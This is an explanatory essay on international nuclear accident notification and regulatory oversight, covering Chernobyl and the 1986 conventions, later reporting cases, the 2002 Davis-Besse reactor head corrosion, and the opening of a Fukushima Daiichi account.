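At about 7 a.m. on Monday 28 April 1986, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, some 1,100 km from Chernobyl, set off a radiation alarm. The contamination had come from outdoors, but the staff first suspected their own reactors, and managers evacuated several hundred people. By the afternoon other Swedish stations had measured raised radiation, and the wind pointed to a source in the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked Soviet agencies whether there had been an accident, and the agencies said they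 knew of none.

At 9:02 p.m. Moscow time, the Soviet television news reported in a few sentences that an accident at Chernobyl had damaged a reactor, that the authorities were helping those affected, and that the government had set up a commission. The statement came almost 68 hours after the explosion and about 12 hours after the alarm at Forsmark. It did not include the time of the accident or any information about the release.

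Soviet officials already knew that the accident was serious. On 27 April they had evacuated 45,000 people from Pripyat, the town 3 km from the plant, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

A warning would have helped other countries even on the third day. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) describes a release that weakened for about five days and then grew again, reaching some eight million curies a day around the ninth day. Radioactive iodine gets into milk and collects in the thyroid, especially in children. Governments can have farmers keep cows off fresh grass and can hand out iodine tablets, which work best before exposure or within hours of it. Poland, though a Soviet ally, discovered the cloud with its own instruments on 28 April and began giving iodine to millions of children the next evening.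 If Moscow had warned it on 26 April, Poland could have had the tablets ready when the cloud arrived.

The Soviet Union had broken no treaty by not reporting the Chernobyl accident, because none required it to. On 9 May, while Hans Blix was visiting Moscow, it offered the IAEA information.

### Why it took six months, after years of failure

Binding international rules had long covered ships and aircraft, which cross borders, but governments regarded the safety of reactors, which stay in one country, as a national matter. In the 1960s the IAEA's members gave up on a draft agreement about helping each other in a nuclear emergency.

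The United States tried again for a treaty in 1981, after Three Mile Island. Mendelowitz (1986), in *International Response to Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns*, described the result to a Senate subcommittee 12 days after the explosion at Chernobyl. Some European governments doubted that a treaty was needed. Others worried about liability, or about how long a treaty would take to negotiate and ratify. They settled for nonbinding guidelines, on assistance in 1984 and on notification in 1985.

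The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) recommended that a country notify its neighbours "forthwith" of an emergency that could affect them. Experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union, took part in the meetings that produced the guidelines. Even a government that followed them might not have reported Chernobyl, because they were written for neighbouring states and the practical test was whether a plant's emergency planning zone crossed the border. Such zones extend a few tens of kilometres at most, and Chernobyl was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest foreign country.

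The experts also thought that a neighbour should not normally protect its people earlier, or more strictly, than the country where the accident happened. This would have avoided confusing the public with conflicting advice. But this view assumed that the country with the damaged reactor would act promptly and openly, and Poland would have been unwise to wait for Soviet advice on milk.

Chernobyl ended the argument about whether a treaty was necessary. In May the leaders of the main Western economies called for more cooperation on nuclear safety, and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international warning system. Government experts met in Vienna on 21 July and by 15 August had drafted two conventions, one on notification and one on assistance. The IAEA's General Conference adopted both on 26 September, and the notification convention came into force on 27 October, six months and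 a day after the accident.

The drafters could work so fast partly because much of the text already existed. The 1985 guidelines covered an actual or possible release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The convention uses nearly the same words and has a similar list of information to exchange. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (United Nations, 1986) also needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave theirs on the first day.

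The convention also required little of governments. They had to report accidents, but no outside body could dictate how they built or ran their reactors. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991) found that five years after Chernobyl, no agreement between nuclear countries made any safety standard compulsory. Some governments, including that of the United States, thought such an agreement would infringe national sovereignty.

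### What a state has to report

The convention requires a state to give notice of an accident that has released radioactive material, or is likely to, if the release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another state. The accident can involve any reactor "wherever located", a plant that makes or reprocesses fuel, a waste store, a shipment of nuclear fuel, or radioactive sources in hospitals and industry. The convention also covers radioactive power supplies in spacecraft. In 1978 a Soviet satellite had scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada.

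The state responsible must then "forthwith" tell the IAEA and every state that the release may affect, either directly or through the IAEA. It has to give the nature, time and place of the accident. It must promptly follow this with whatever it knows about:

- the cause and likely course of the accident
- the amount, composition and height of the release
- the weather
- radiation measurements
- the steps it is taking to protect people outside the plant.

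It must keep updating this information and, as far as practicable, answer questions from the states affected. Each party also names a contact point that is staffed day and night. A forecaster in Stockholm needs to know the height of the plume and the wind to estimate where the plume will go.

Information about an accident's causes is harder to rely on. The Soviet delegation left out the role of the control rods when it explained Chernobyl in August 1986, and a government could make a similar omission under the convention. Other states can ask questions but have no right to inspect the plant.

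The Convention gives no number for the threshold and no deadline for "forthwith" or "promptly." The country with the accident therefore decides, at least at first, whether it has to report. It may not yet know whether the release will reach a border, and it will be under pressure to be optimistic.

Three Mile Island probably would not have required notification under the convention. Half the core melted, but the containment held and the plant was hundreds of kilometres from Canada. The 1975 Leningrad accident may well have required it, since the plant stands on the Gulf of Finland and the release may have been large.

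The convention's list of accidents that states must report does not include nuclear weapons accidents or weapon tests. Under Article 3, a state "may notify" others about them. The nuclear powers were unwilling to accept binding rules for their weapons, and India complained about the omission when it signed. But the list covers both civilian and military reactors and fuel plants, so a state can be required to report a leak from a military reactor.

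The convention sets no penalties. States that disagree must first negotiate. After a year, either side can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them has opted out. The IAEA's record of reservations shows that China opted out when it signed. A ruling years later can't help a country that needed to know that week whether its milk was safe. The main sanction is embarrassment, and governments that hide a release are now much more likely to face it because their neighbours have many more instruments that can detect one.

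The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 132 states and four international organisations as parties. The states include all 31 countries that the agency marks as having a working nuclear power plant. Kyrgyzstan joined in October 2025. North Korea, which has reactors but no power plant, signed in 1986 but is not listed as a party.

### The Assistance Convention

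The second treaty came into force on 26 February 1987 and has 128 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. The treaty deals with the problems that had blocked the American proposal in 1981.

In an IAEA survey published in 1982, 44 of 56 countries said they might need help after a serious nuclear accident at home. Mendelowitz noted that the number of technical support staff at Three Mile Island grew from ten to almost 2,000 within two weeks, which would be hard for a country with one reactor to match.

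Foreign engineers who helped could face lawsuits, for example from people downwind if they advised a crew to vent a containment and the wind then changed. Under the convention, the country that asks for help normally takes over such claims, and it cannot sue its helpers unless they caused harm deliberately. That country also exempts them from arrest and from taxes on their equipment. Governments can opt out of some of these terms. No government has to send help, but it must say quickly whether it can and on what conditions.

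The treaty also covers emergencies that don't involve reactors. In 1987, Brazil asked the IAEA for help after scavengers in the city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source and four people died.

### The reporting channel and the INES scale

The IAEA receives notifications at its Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna, which is on call around the clock. National authorities file reports on a protected website that other governments can read. The IAEA must pass on a notification at once, even to an affected state that belongs to neither the convention nor the agency. It also rehearses the system in exercises, such as one in May 2005 in which countries exchanged information for two days about an imaginary accident at Romania's Cernavoda plant.

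The agency's other weakness is money. nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reported in September that the United States and China, which together owe 45% of the annual budget, were paying increasingly late. In June, Rafael Grossi warned that without significant payments soon, the IAEA would be unable to meet its legal obligations, which include running the notification system.

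The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to help the public understand the severity of nuclear events. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Experts have since rated older accidents as well.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 |
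| 6 | Serious accident | Explosion of a waste tank at Mayak, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura fuel plant, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Fire at Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | Failure of emergency power at Forsmark, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | A minor breach of operating limits |

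A rating depends on the release, the damage inside the plant and the safety systems that failed. This is why Three Mile Island rates a 5 although it harmed few people outside the plant, if any, and Forsmark in 2006 rates a 2 although it released nothing.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is separate from the convention and from countries' emergency plans. The country where the event happened chooses the rating, often before it has all the facts, and may revise it later. A low early rating can mislead people who treat it as a forecast of how serious the event will become.

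### How states have reported since 1986

The Fukushima accident was the Convention's largest test. Japan told the IAEA about the emergency on 11 March 2011, the day of the earthquake and tsunami, so no country had to learn of it from its own monitors. Information then came more slowly than others wanted. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's Director General, flew to Tokyo a week later to ask for faster and fuller reports. Japan rated the accident a 4 on 12 March, a 5 on 18 March and a 7 only on 12 April. In early April the plant's owner released more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea, and South Korea complained that Japan had not told it beforehand. This was still far better than the Soviet silence in 1986. The delays came partly because the plant's crew had lost its instruments and did not know the state of the reactors, so Japan could not have reported it, whatever the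 Convention required.

Notification failed more clearly in 2017. In late September and early October, monitoring stations across Europe detected the fission product ruthenium-106. They found almost nothing else with it, which ruled out a reactor accident and pointed to a plant that reprocesses fuel or makes radioactive sources. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a release, and none reported one. French experts traced the air back to the region between the Volga and the Urals, which includes Mayak, Russia's reprocessing complex and the site of the 1957 explosion. In November Russia's weather service acknowledged that it had measured very high levels near Mayak in late September. Rosatom, which runs the site, denied that the ruthenium came from there, and no country has accepted responsibility.

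It is not certain that anyone broke the convention. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to harm people, so a government could argue that the release had no safety significance for another state. French experts judged that people within a few kilometres of the source might have needed protection, but that would have been their own government's responsibility. Neighbouring states mainly lacked an explanation, and the treaty gives them a claim only if a release endangers them.

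At Zaporizhzhia, two governments might have the duty to notify. The convention applies to facilities of a state, or of companies "under its jurisdiction or control". Ukraine lawfully owns the plant, Russia controls it, and both are parties to the convention. On 4 March 2022, hours after fighting started a fire at the site, Ukraine's regulator told the IAEA about the fire and reported normal radiation levels. The IAEA has since had its own experts at the plant, so it depends less on either government for information.

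The two sides still blame each other for attacks. In September, the head of Rosatom told Grossi that Ukrainian drones and artillery had carried out more than 750 attacks in the area in four and a half months, killing 20 people (Teslova, 2026, *Rosatom chief, UN nuclear watchdog director general discuss Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's safety*). These figures come from Rosatom, which runs the occupied plant.

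Attacks have also raised the question of whether deliberate damage is an "accident", which the convention leaves open. In practice the IAEA has handled reports the same way whatever the cause, and its operating manual has covered malicious acts since 2004. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran told the IAEA that radiation outside the sites had not risen, and the agency passed this on. The convention did not require Israel or the United States to notify anyone, because it covers only a state's own facilities and activities. A government under attack may have reasons to conceal the damage, and its neighbours then have to rely on that government or on their own monitors.

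Events at Chernobyl have needed reporting again. Russian troops took the site on 24 February 2022, and radiation readings in the exclusion zone rose above their control levels. According to the World Nuclear Association, Ukraine's regulator thought heavy vehicles had probably stirred up the soil. In February 2025 a drone pierced the steel shelter over Unit 4. IAEA staff stationed there heard the explosion, and the agency announced it the same morning.

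On 26 April 2026, the fortieth anniversary of the Chernobyl disaster, delegates meeting in Kyiv issued a joint statement that called its legacy a global responsibility. SigmaLive's *Reaffirmed commitment to Chernobyl safety 40 years after disaster* (2026) reports that they welcomed a December 2025 UN General Assembly resolution on studying and reducing the disaster's effects. The text of the notification convention has not changed since 1986. In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the IAEA's General Conference that attacks on nuclear facilities were rising, according to nuclear-news' *IAEA General Conference opens amid growing nuclear proliferation concerns* (2026).

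### Near misses and the Incident Reporting System

The convention does not require a state to report an event that stays inside the plant. Neither the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 nor the Soviet measurements of 1983 that revealed the fault in the RBMK's control rods would have required notification. Governments can voluntarily share information about such events through the Incident Reporting System, now called the International Reporting System for Operating Experience.

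The convention also grew out of Three Mile Island. American officials learned only after that accident that operators at Beznau in Switzerland had dealt with a similar failure in 1974. In January 1980 the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency set up a system for its members to report incidents, and by March 1984 they had filed more than 450 reports, over half of them American. The IAEA started its own system in 1983 to include the Soviet bloc and developing countries.

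The United States hesitated to join the IAEA's reporting system because its officials expected the Soviet Union to read American reports and send little in return. In September 1983, at a meeting of the two agencies, Soviet experts described a serious accident for the first time. A fire much like the one at Browns Ferry had disabled the controls at the Armenian plant the year before. The report was useful, but foreign experts learned of the control rod tests that began two months later only after the Chernobyl accident.

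The American suspicion was therefore partly right, though staying out gave the Soviet Union no reason to send more. The United States had agreed to join by the time Mendelowitz testified. He also said the NRC knew of 151 significant or potentially significant incidents at foreign plants between 1971 and August 1984. The list included none from the Soviet bloc because the NRC had no information from there. The NRC had released the list to the public only the week he testified.

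The two agencies now run a single system. Each country has a coordinator, usually at the regulator, who selects events that might interest others and reports their causes and lessons. Only regulators and other approved users can read the reports. Countries submit very roughly 80 to 100 a year, or about one for every five reactors in the world. The system is meant only for events with lessons for others, but it almost certainly misses many of these.

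The system has weaknesses because it is voluntary. Countries differ greatly in how much they report, and a report may arrive many months after the event, once the national investigation is complete. No one checks whether plants elsewhere have acted on a report, whereas INPO does this for its most important reports in the United States. WANO's exchange between operators covers some of the same events, and WANO can follow them up in peer reviews, but it too depends on plants being willing to report.

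Making reports compulsory might help less than it seems, because the coordinator would still judge which events to report. After Davis-Besse in 1977, the NRC had a legal right to the facts and still described the event as a valve malfunction. A government could also hide a near miss much more easily than a release. Sweden detected Chernobyl without Soviet help, but no instrument in another country can detect a valve that stuck open or a control rod that briefly raised the power.

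## Davis-Besse, 2002: a corroded reactor head and fading vigilance

By early 2002, acid had eaten through the steel at the top of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the relief valve had stuck open in 1977. Usually only a plant's staff and its national regulator can detect a near miss inside the reactor building, and here both failed to notice the damage for years. The utility, FirstEnergy, had received warnings from other plants about this kind of damage, and the NRC had inspectors on site.

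### The cavity

On 5 March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown, contractors were repairing a cracked tube in the reactor vessel head, the vessel's 80-ton steel lid. As they withdrew their cutting machine, the tube tipped to one side because corrosion had destroyed the steel, about 17 centimetres thick, that should have held it upright.

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* puts the cavity beside the tube at 20 to 30 square inches (130 to 190 square centimetres). It went through the head to the stainless steel lining, which is about 5 millimetres thick. The lining protects the head from corrosion but was not designed to contain the reactor's pressure. The water, at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, pushed on the exposed patch with a force equal to the weight of 20 to 30 tonnes. The lining held, but GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) says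 it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

The damage began when a long lengthwise crack worked through the wall of nozzle 3, one of 69 tubes that passed through the reactor head so that the control rods could reach the core. The nozzles were made of Alloy 600, a nickel alloy that resists ordinary corrosion but can crack after years under stress in hot water. Cooling water seeped out through the crack, between the nozzle and the head. As in other pressurised water reactors, this water contained boric acid, because boron absorbs neutrons and helps to control the chain reaction.

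Engineers expected such a leak to do little harm because water escaping from a hot reactor usually flashes to steam and leaves dry boric acid crystals, which hardly corrode steel. But evaporation also concentrates the acid in the remaining liquid, as GAO's consultants explained, and a wet, corrosive layer can persist under a dry crust. Tests had shown that such a solution could eat away about 10 centimetres of steel a year, enough to get through the head in 20 months. At Davis-Besse it probably took longer, since NRC inspectors thought the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years.

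FirstEnergy later estimated the leak from nozzle 3 at 0.025 gallons (less than 100 millilitres) a minute. The NRC allowed a plant to run with 40 times as much leakage from unidentified sources. It allowed no leakage through the vessel or its nozzles, but the plant's instruments could not distinguish a nozzle leak from other unidentified leakage.

If the lining had burst, the plant would have had a loss-of-coolant accident and needed its emergency pumps. In 2004 the NRC estimated that the lining would have lasted another 2 to 13 months, with large uncertainties about how fast the cracks and corrosion were growing. Its precursor programme later estimated the chance of core damage at 0.006, or about one in 170. This probability also reflects faults in the emergency cooling system found during the shutdown. After a leak, debris could have blocked the sump from which the pumps recirculate water,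 or damaged the high-pressure pumps.

### Warnings from other plants

Boric acid had been corroding American reactors for decades. In 1987 two plants, Turkey Point in Florida and Salem in New Jersey, found serious corrosion on their reactor heads. The NRC described both cases in supplements to a notice that required no action. In 1988 it sent a stronger letter asking every utility with a pressurised water reactor to set up a programme to find and assess boric acid leaks, but left out the details about reactor heads.

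The warning about cracked nozzles came from France, where a 1991 pressure test at the third reactor of the Bugey plant revealed a leaking nozzle in the reactor head. The French regulator worried that a nozzle might break off and that the leak might corrode the head. It required operators to remove the insulation and inspect the bare metal at every refuelling outage, and to test the nozzles electrically for cracks too small to leak. Plants with signs of cracking had to test more often. This became so expensive that French operators found it cheaper to replace the heads.

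American utilities said in their 1993 safety assessments that lengthwise cracks would grow slowly and that staff would see boric acid on the head long before corrosion became dangerous. The NRC agreed, although it suggested more sensitive leak detectors, which no American plant installed. Neither the NRC nor the industry checked whether plants were doing the inspections on which this argument depended.

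They also had a weak reason for treating the French cracks as a foreign problem. A 1994 report for the NRC listed signs of cracking in 101 of 4,181 nozzles at 67 foreign plants. Inspectors had found none at the single American plant it used for comparison, Point Beach in Wisconsin, and the report attributed the difference to how manufacturers had made the nozzles. But utilities inspected three American reactors that year and found cracks in the other two, at Oconee and D.C. Cook.

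Draft notes from the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) state that the agency never asked the French why they were replacing their reactor heads. The final report is milder, saying that the relevant NRC staff generally knew that the French distrusted formulas for predicting which nozzles would crack, but knew less about the other reasons for the French policy.

### Signs inside the plant

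FirstEnergy's staff dealt with the symptoms of the leak for years.

| Date | What staff saw | What the utility did |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 onwards | Small openings around the head made it hard to inspect or clean | Cancelled a plan for larger openings, revived it in 1994, then postponed it at least 11 times |
| 1996 | Rust-coloured boric acid on the head, about half of which staff could inspect | Left some of it there, and blamed old leaks from flanges higher up |
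| 1998 | Boric acid had badly corroded three nuts on a valve in the cooling circuit, dissolving one completely | Gave some staff an hour's training on corrosion |
| 1998 to 2001 | Boric acid clogged the coolers for the containment air | Cleaned them 28 times, until it became routine |
| 1999 | Rust clogged the filters of the radiation monitors | Installed extra air filters and moved the points where the monitors drew in air |
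| April 2000 | So much red-brown boric acid that it blocked the inspection camera | Washed the head with hot water, left the deposits near the centre and restarted |

The rust in the filters was probably the clearest sign. In 1999 a laboratory found that the particles were very fine and had probably come from a very small steam leak. A leaking relief valve explained much of the lost water that spring, but after the utility fixed it, the leakage remained at least twice its earlier level. The monitors that clogged hundreds of times were detecting a leak from the reactor, as they were meant to.

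FirstEnergy later said that the signs "were all recognised, but no collective significance was recognised", according to Nuclear Engineering International. This seems true of many of the staff, but some knew enough to recognise what the signs meant. In May 2001, a year after staff had filmed red-brown deposits on the reactor head, one of the plant's engineers presented lessons from the corroded valve at an industry workshop, including the failure to recognise that red-brown boric acid meant major corrosion.

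The NRC had the same evidence. According to GAO, a FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of the two resident inspectors photographs of the rusty head in 2000. The inspector did not remember them, but said they would not have worried him. The NRC's senior inspector at the plant knew about the boric acid but did not ask his supervisor or anyone else to follow up, because he trusted the plant to clean it off.

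### The shutdown order of 2001

In spring 2001, engineers at Oconee found cracks running around several nozzles. These are more dangerous than lengthwise cracks, because a nozzle that cracks most of the way round can break off and shoot out of the head. In August the NRC asked the plants most likely to have such cracks to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling outage, at the end of March 2002.

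By then all six other Babcock & Wilcox reactors had cracked, leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down. Their lawyers and managers had no rules for such a decision, so they used the five safety principles the NRC applies to licence changes. In September the staff judged that the plant met only one of the five, and they later doubted that it met that one.

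At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the shutdown order was with the commissioners and asked whether the company could offer anything to avoid it. The next day FirstEnergy proposed to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor about 4°C cooler, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. The NRC accepted within days. One official called the measures "window dressing", since slightly cooler water would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. The NRC later learned that the operator would also have other duties.

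The risk estimate behind the decision multiplied two numbers. The NRC put the chance of a nozzle breaking and causing a loss-of-coolant accident at one in 50 per year, and the chance that this would damage the core at one in 370:

$$\frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{370} \approx \frac{1}{18{,}500} \text{ per year}$$

The NRC calculated that running the plant for the extra seven weeks added a core damage risk of about one in 200,000. Expressed as a yearly rate, that increase would have roughly doubled the plant's core damage frequency, and it was more than five times what the NRC would normally accept in a licence change. Officials told GAO that the risk was temporary and that they had accepted higher ones elsewhere.

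The estimate's omissions mattered more. It covered only a nozzle breaking off, and ignored lengthwise cracks and corrosion of the head. It also had no margin of error, which GAO's consultants thought would have been large enough to make the number of little use. The later precursor score, which covers up to a year of operation, is about 100 times the yearly figure the NRC used in 2001. The NRC did not know about the cavity or the faults in the emergency cooling system, but it did know that boric acid had corroded two other reactor heads.

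NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, stressed in a critique that the staff had spent much longer deliberating over the order than over the decision to drop it. The NRC's Inspector General went further in December 2002, concluding that the staff had dropped the order largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Richard Meserve, the agency's chairman, replied for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003) that one of the Inspector General's five findings was partly correct and that the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the charge, because the agency had not documented the key meetings. The NRC sent FirstEnergy a written explanation a year after the decision.

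GAO also questioned the NRC's standard of proof. NRC officials thought they needed direct evidence of a leak to shut the plant for breaking its leakage limits, but they could get that evidence only by shutting it down and inspecting it. If six similar reactors all have the fault, it is reasonable to make the owner of the seventh prove that their reactor does not.

### Misleading information and penalties

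FirstEnergy's presentations made the plant look better than it was. In April 2001 it told an NRC commissioner that staff had cleaned and inspected the head at earlier outages, although they had cleaned only part of it. That autumn it showed the NRC still images of clean nozzles but not the video of the deposits from 2000. A former manager said he had told the NRC that some boric acid remained. The NRC's task force thought the agency might have found the leak a few months sooner if it had reviewed the plant's records itself.

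In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest ever. In January 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that its employees had knowingly misled the regulator. Juries later convicted two former employees of concealing information from the NRC. The two-year shutdown cost the company about $640 million, far more than the penalties combined.

### What INPO saw

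INPO usually evaluates plants every two years, so its teams probably visited Davis-Besse at least twice while the head was corroding. The task force found that some outside reviews had noted the plant's history of leaks and its corroded valve but had not connected them to the other signs. It did not name the reviewers. Because INPO keeps its reports and grades secret, the public cannot tell whether its evaluators missed the problem or warned managers who did nothing.

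In either case, INPO did not get the plant to find the leak. In November 2002 it told its members to study the case with their managers, assess their own safety culture and list any unexplained conditions at their plants. The list fits Davis-Besse best, because it would have forced someone to write down that rust was coming from an unknown source.

### How vigilance declined

Declining vigilance was only part of the problem. Engineers already believed that dry boric acid was harmless before the cavity formed, and the mistaken safety assessments date from 1993. But the checks that could have exposed those mistakes weakened in the following years.

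Davis-Besse's engineering budget fell by almost 60% after inflation between 1991 and 2001, and the number of engineers fell from 218 to 123. By 2002, 11 of the 21 engineers responsible for particular systems had less than three years' experience in that role. The engineer who coordinated the corrosion programme also looked after several cooling systems. During the 2000 outage, workers removed the equipment for washing the head after one day, without consulting the engineer in charge, and reinstalled the head on schedule. Quality auditors then praised the cleaning after reading the paperwork, without looking at the head or the videos.

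The NRC was cutting back too. After Three Mile Island it had created an office to analyse operating experience, but in 1999 it closed that office to save money and divided the work among other offices. In 1991 it had written an optional procedure for inspecting boric acid programmes. Inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years, and never at Davis-Besse. The NRC cancelled it in September 2001 for lack of use. Across the country, inspection hours fell by more than a third between 1995 and 2001.

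Davis-Besse got even less attention than most plants because it had good ratings. The regional office sensibly sent its people to three other plants that were in long shutdowns. In 1999, when the rust appeared, inspectors spent 1,422 hours at Davis-Besse, compared with an average of 2,558 at other single-reactor sites in the region. For about a year the plant had one resident inspector instead of two. Less inspection meant fewer chances to find problems, which helped the plant keep its good ratings. Until the corrosion was discovered, the plant had received only green ratings under the system introduced in 2000.

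The usual performance measures also favoured a plant like this. Cleaning the coolers while the reactor was running avoided a shutdown, so the leak did not add to unplanned outages. Staying in operation therefore served both production and the plant's good record, and the hole could keep growing without anyone deciding to neglect safety.

### The case that the system worked

The events of 2002 also support a more favourable view. Engineers at Oconee found a new kind of crack, the NRC told every similar plant to look for it, and within months the inspection at Davis-Besse led to the discovery of the cavity. The lining held, and no other plant seemed to be heading for similar damage. The NRC then required thorough head inspections everywhere, trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion and kept Davis-Besse shut until FirstEnergy had replaced the head and changed the plant's management.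 GAO itself thought severe head corrosion was unlikely to recur soon, and no near miss since has been as serious.

The warning from Oconee may well have prevented a loss-of-coolant accident at Davis-Besse. The plant refuelled every two years, so if staff had restarted it in spring 2002 without examining the nozzles closely, their next opportunity would have come in 2004. The NRC estimated that the lining would have lasted 13 months at most.

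But the inspectors were looking for cracked nozzles when they found that a piece of the head was missing, and they inspected it only after the utility had resisted for months. Only a lining that was not designed to do so was holding in the water. The plant already had years of evidence of the problem, so the system caught it very late.

The task force's main conclusion was that the event could have been prevented, but the NRC was slow to make changes. By March 2004 it had carried out 21 of the 51 recommendations that GAO was tracking. It had indefinitely postponed one on how to calculate the risk from parts that fail by slowly wearing away, such as reactor vessels. GAO also wanted the agency to look for early signs of a deteriorating safety culture. The NRC objected that this would amount to managing the plants, but in 2006 it added safety culture to its oversight programme.

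### Oversight since the 2025 executive order

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to reform the NRC, which he accused of guarding against remote risks at too high a cost. Much of the order concerns licensing, with decisions due within 18 months for new reactors and within a year for extensions of existing licences. The order also told the agency to cut staff, except where licensing needed more people, and to revise its programme of inspections and ratings to remove unnecessary burdens. It set a deadline of November 2026 for the final rules.

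The order also cut the work of the NRC's outside advisory committee to the minimum required by law. Before Three Mile Island, this committee had asked for further study of possible accidents. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause, which made the agency less independent of the White House.

The NRC has a reasonable case for its plan to inspect less, since plants perform much better than in 1979 and inspectors usually find little in an hour at a good plant. But the NRC also relied on good performance when it cut inspections around 2000, and its ratings of Davis-Besse were wrong.

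The effect of cutting inspections depends largely on which ones the NRC drops. At Davis-Besse, the most useful would have been a look at the reactor head during refuelling and a check that the utility had kept its promises about boric acid. Neither would have taken many hours, but both would have been easy to cut at a plant with a green rating.

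## Fukushima Daiichi, 2011: a test of the institutions built after Chernobyl

Japan belonged to the institutions that grew out of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Its utilities were founding members of WANO, its government had joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and its regulator had invited IAEA reviewers to Tokyo in 2007. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the electricity at Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant on the Pacific coast owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactor cores melted. Plants in several other countries, and two on the same coast, were better protected against flooding.

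### The accident

At 2:46 p.m. on 11 March, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan, struck off the coast. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically. The earthquake knocked out every power line to the plant, so the emergency diesel generators started.

The largest wave arrived 51 minutes later. The water reached 14 to 15 metres above sea level, and the main buildings stood at 10 metres. It flooded the generators and the electrical switchgear. It also destroyed the seawater pumps, which stood at 4 metres and were used to remove heat from the reactors and cool most of the generators. Eleven of the 12 generators in service failed, leaving only an air-cooled one at Unit 6 running.

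Units 1 and 2 also lost their batteries, so their shared control room had almost no working instruments. Each reactor had one cooling system that could run for a while without outside electricity. The operators at Unit 1 had been switching theirs on and off to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly, and it happened to be off when the power failed. They regained a few instruments almost three hours later, when the fuel was already close to being damaged.

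| Reactor | Emergency cooling failed | Fuel damage began | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | After about 1 hour | After 3 to 4 hours | Hydrogen explosion after 25 hours |
| Unit 3 | After about 35 hours | After 42 to 44 hours | Hydrogen explosion after 68 hours |
| Unit 2 | After about 70 hours | After about 77 hours | Damage to the containment after 87 hours |

All times are measured from the earthquake. Hydrogen also leaked from Unit 3 into Unit 4, which had been shut down for inspection, and blew up its building.

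Workers took batteries from their own cars to power the instruments. The manual was missing some of the diagrams they needed to release pressure from the containments, according to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). The Diet, Japan's parliament, set up the commission with legal powers to demand documents, and the commission interviewed 1,167 people. It estimated that the accident released about a sixth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl. About 150,000 people left their homes, and 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died in March 2011 from complications of the evacuation.

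### Four lessons that did not change the plant

In December 1999 a storm surge at high tide flooded parts of two reactors at Blayais in south-western France and cut off some of their power. The French regulator found that the dykes were too low and that water could get into rooms with emergency equipment. It told all 19 French nuclear stations to identify every way a flood could reach them. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) reports that the improvements took seven years and cost 110 million euros, or about 6 million per station.

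The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, to which Japan belonged, studied the Blayais flood between 1999 and 2001. Japanese officials told Acton and Hibbs that their experts knew of the flood but had not rigorously re-examined flood protection at home. People had analysed the problem and told others, but nobody in Japan had to act on it. The same thing happened after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 flooded the seawater pumps at the Madras plant in India. Japan was one of the two main supporters of an IAEA project on tsunami hazards that followed, but the findings did not reach Fukushima Daiichi in time.

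When a core overheats, steam and hydrogen can build up until the containment leaks or breaks, so operators may have to release gas through a vent. A large filter on the vent can remove much of the radioactive material first. European regulators began to require such filters after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but American and Japanese regulators did not (von Hippel, 2019, *The past and future of nuclear regulation*). Von Hippel blames unfiltered gas from the three containments for contamination that forced about 100,000 people to move away for years.

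That probably overstates what filters would have done. In the Diet commission's timeline, crews vented Units 1 and 3 but not Unit 2, and a mass release occurred on the morning Unit 2's containment was damaged. A filter cleans only the gas that goes through the vent. Still, crews with filters might have been more willing to vent early, before the containments leaked.

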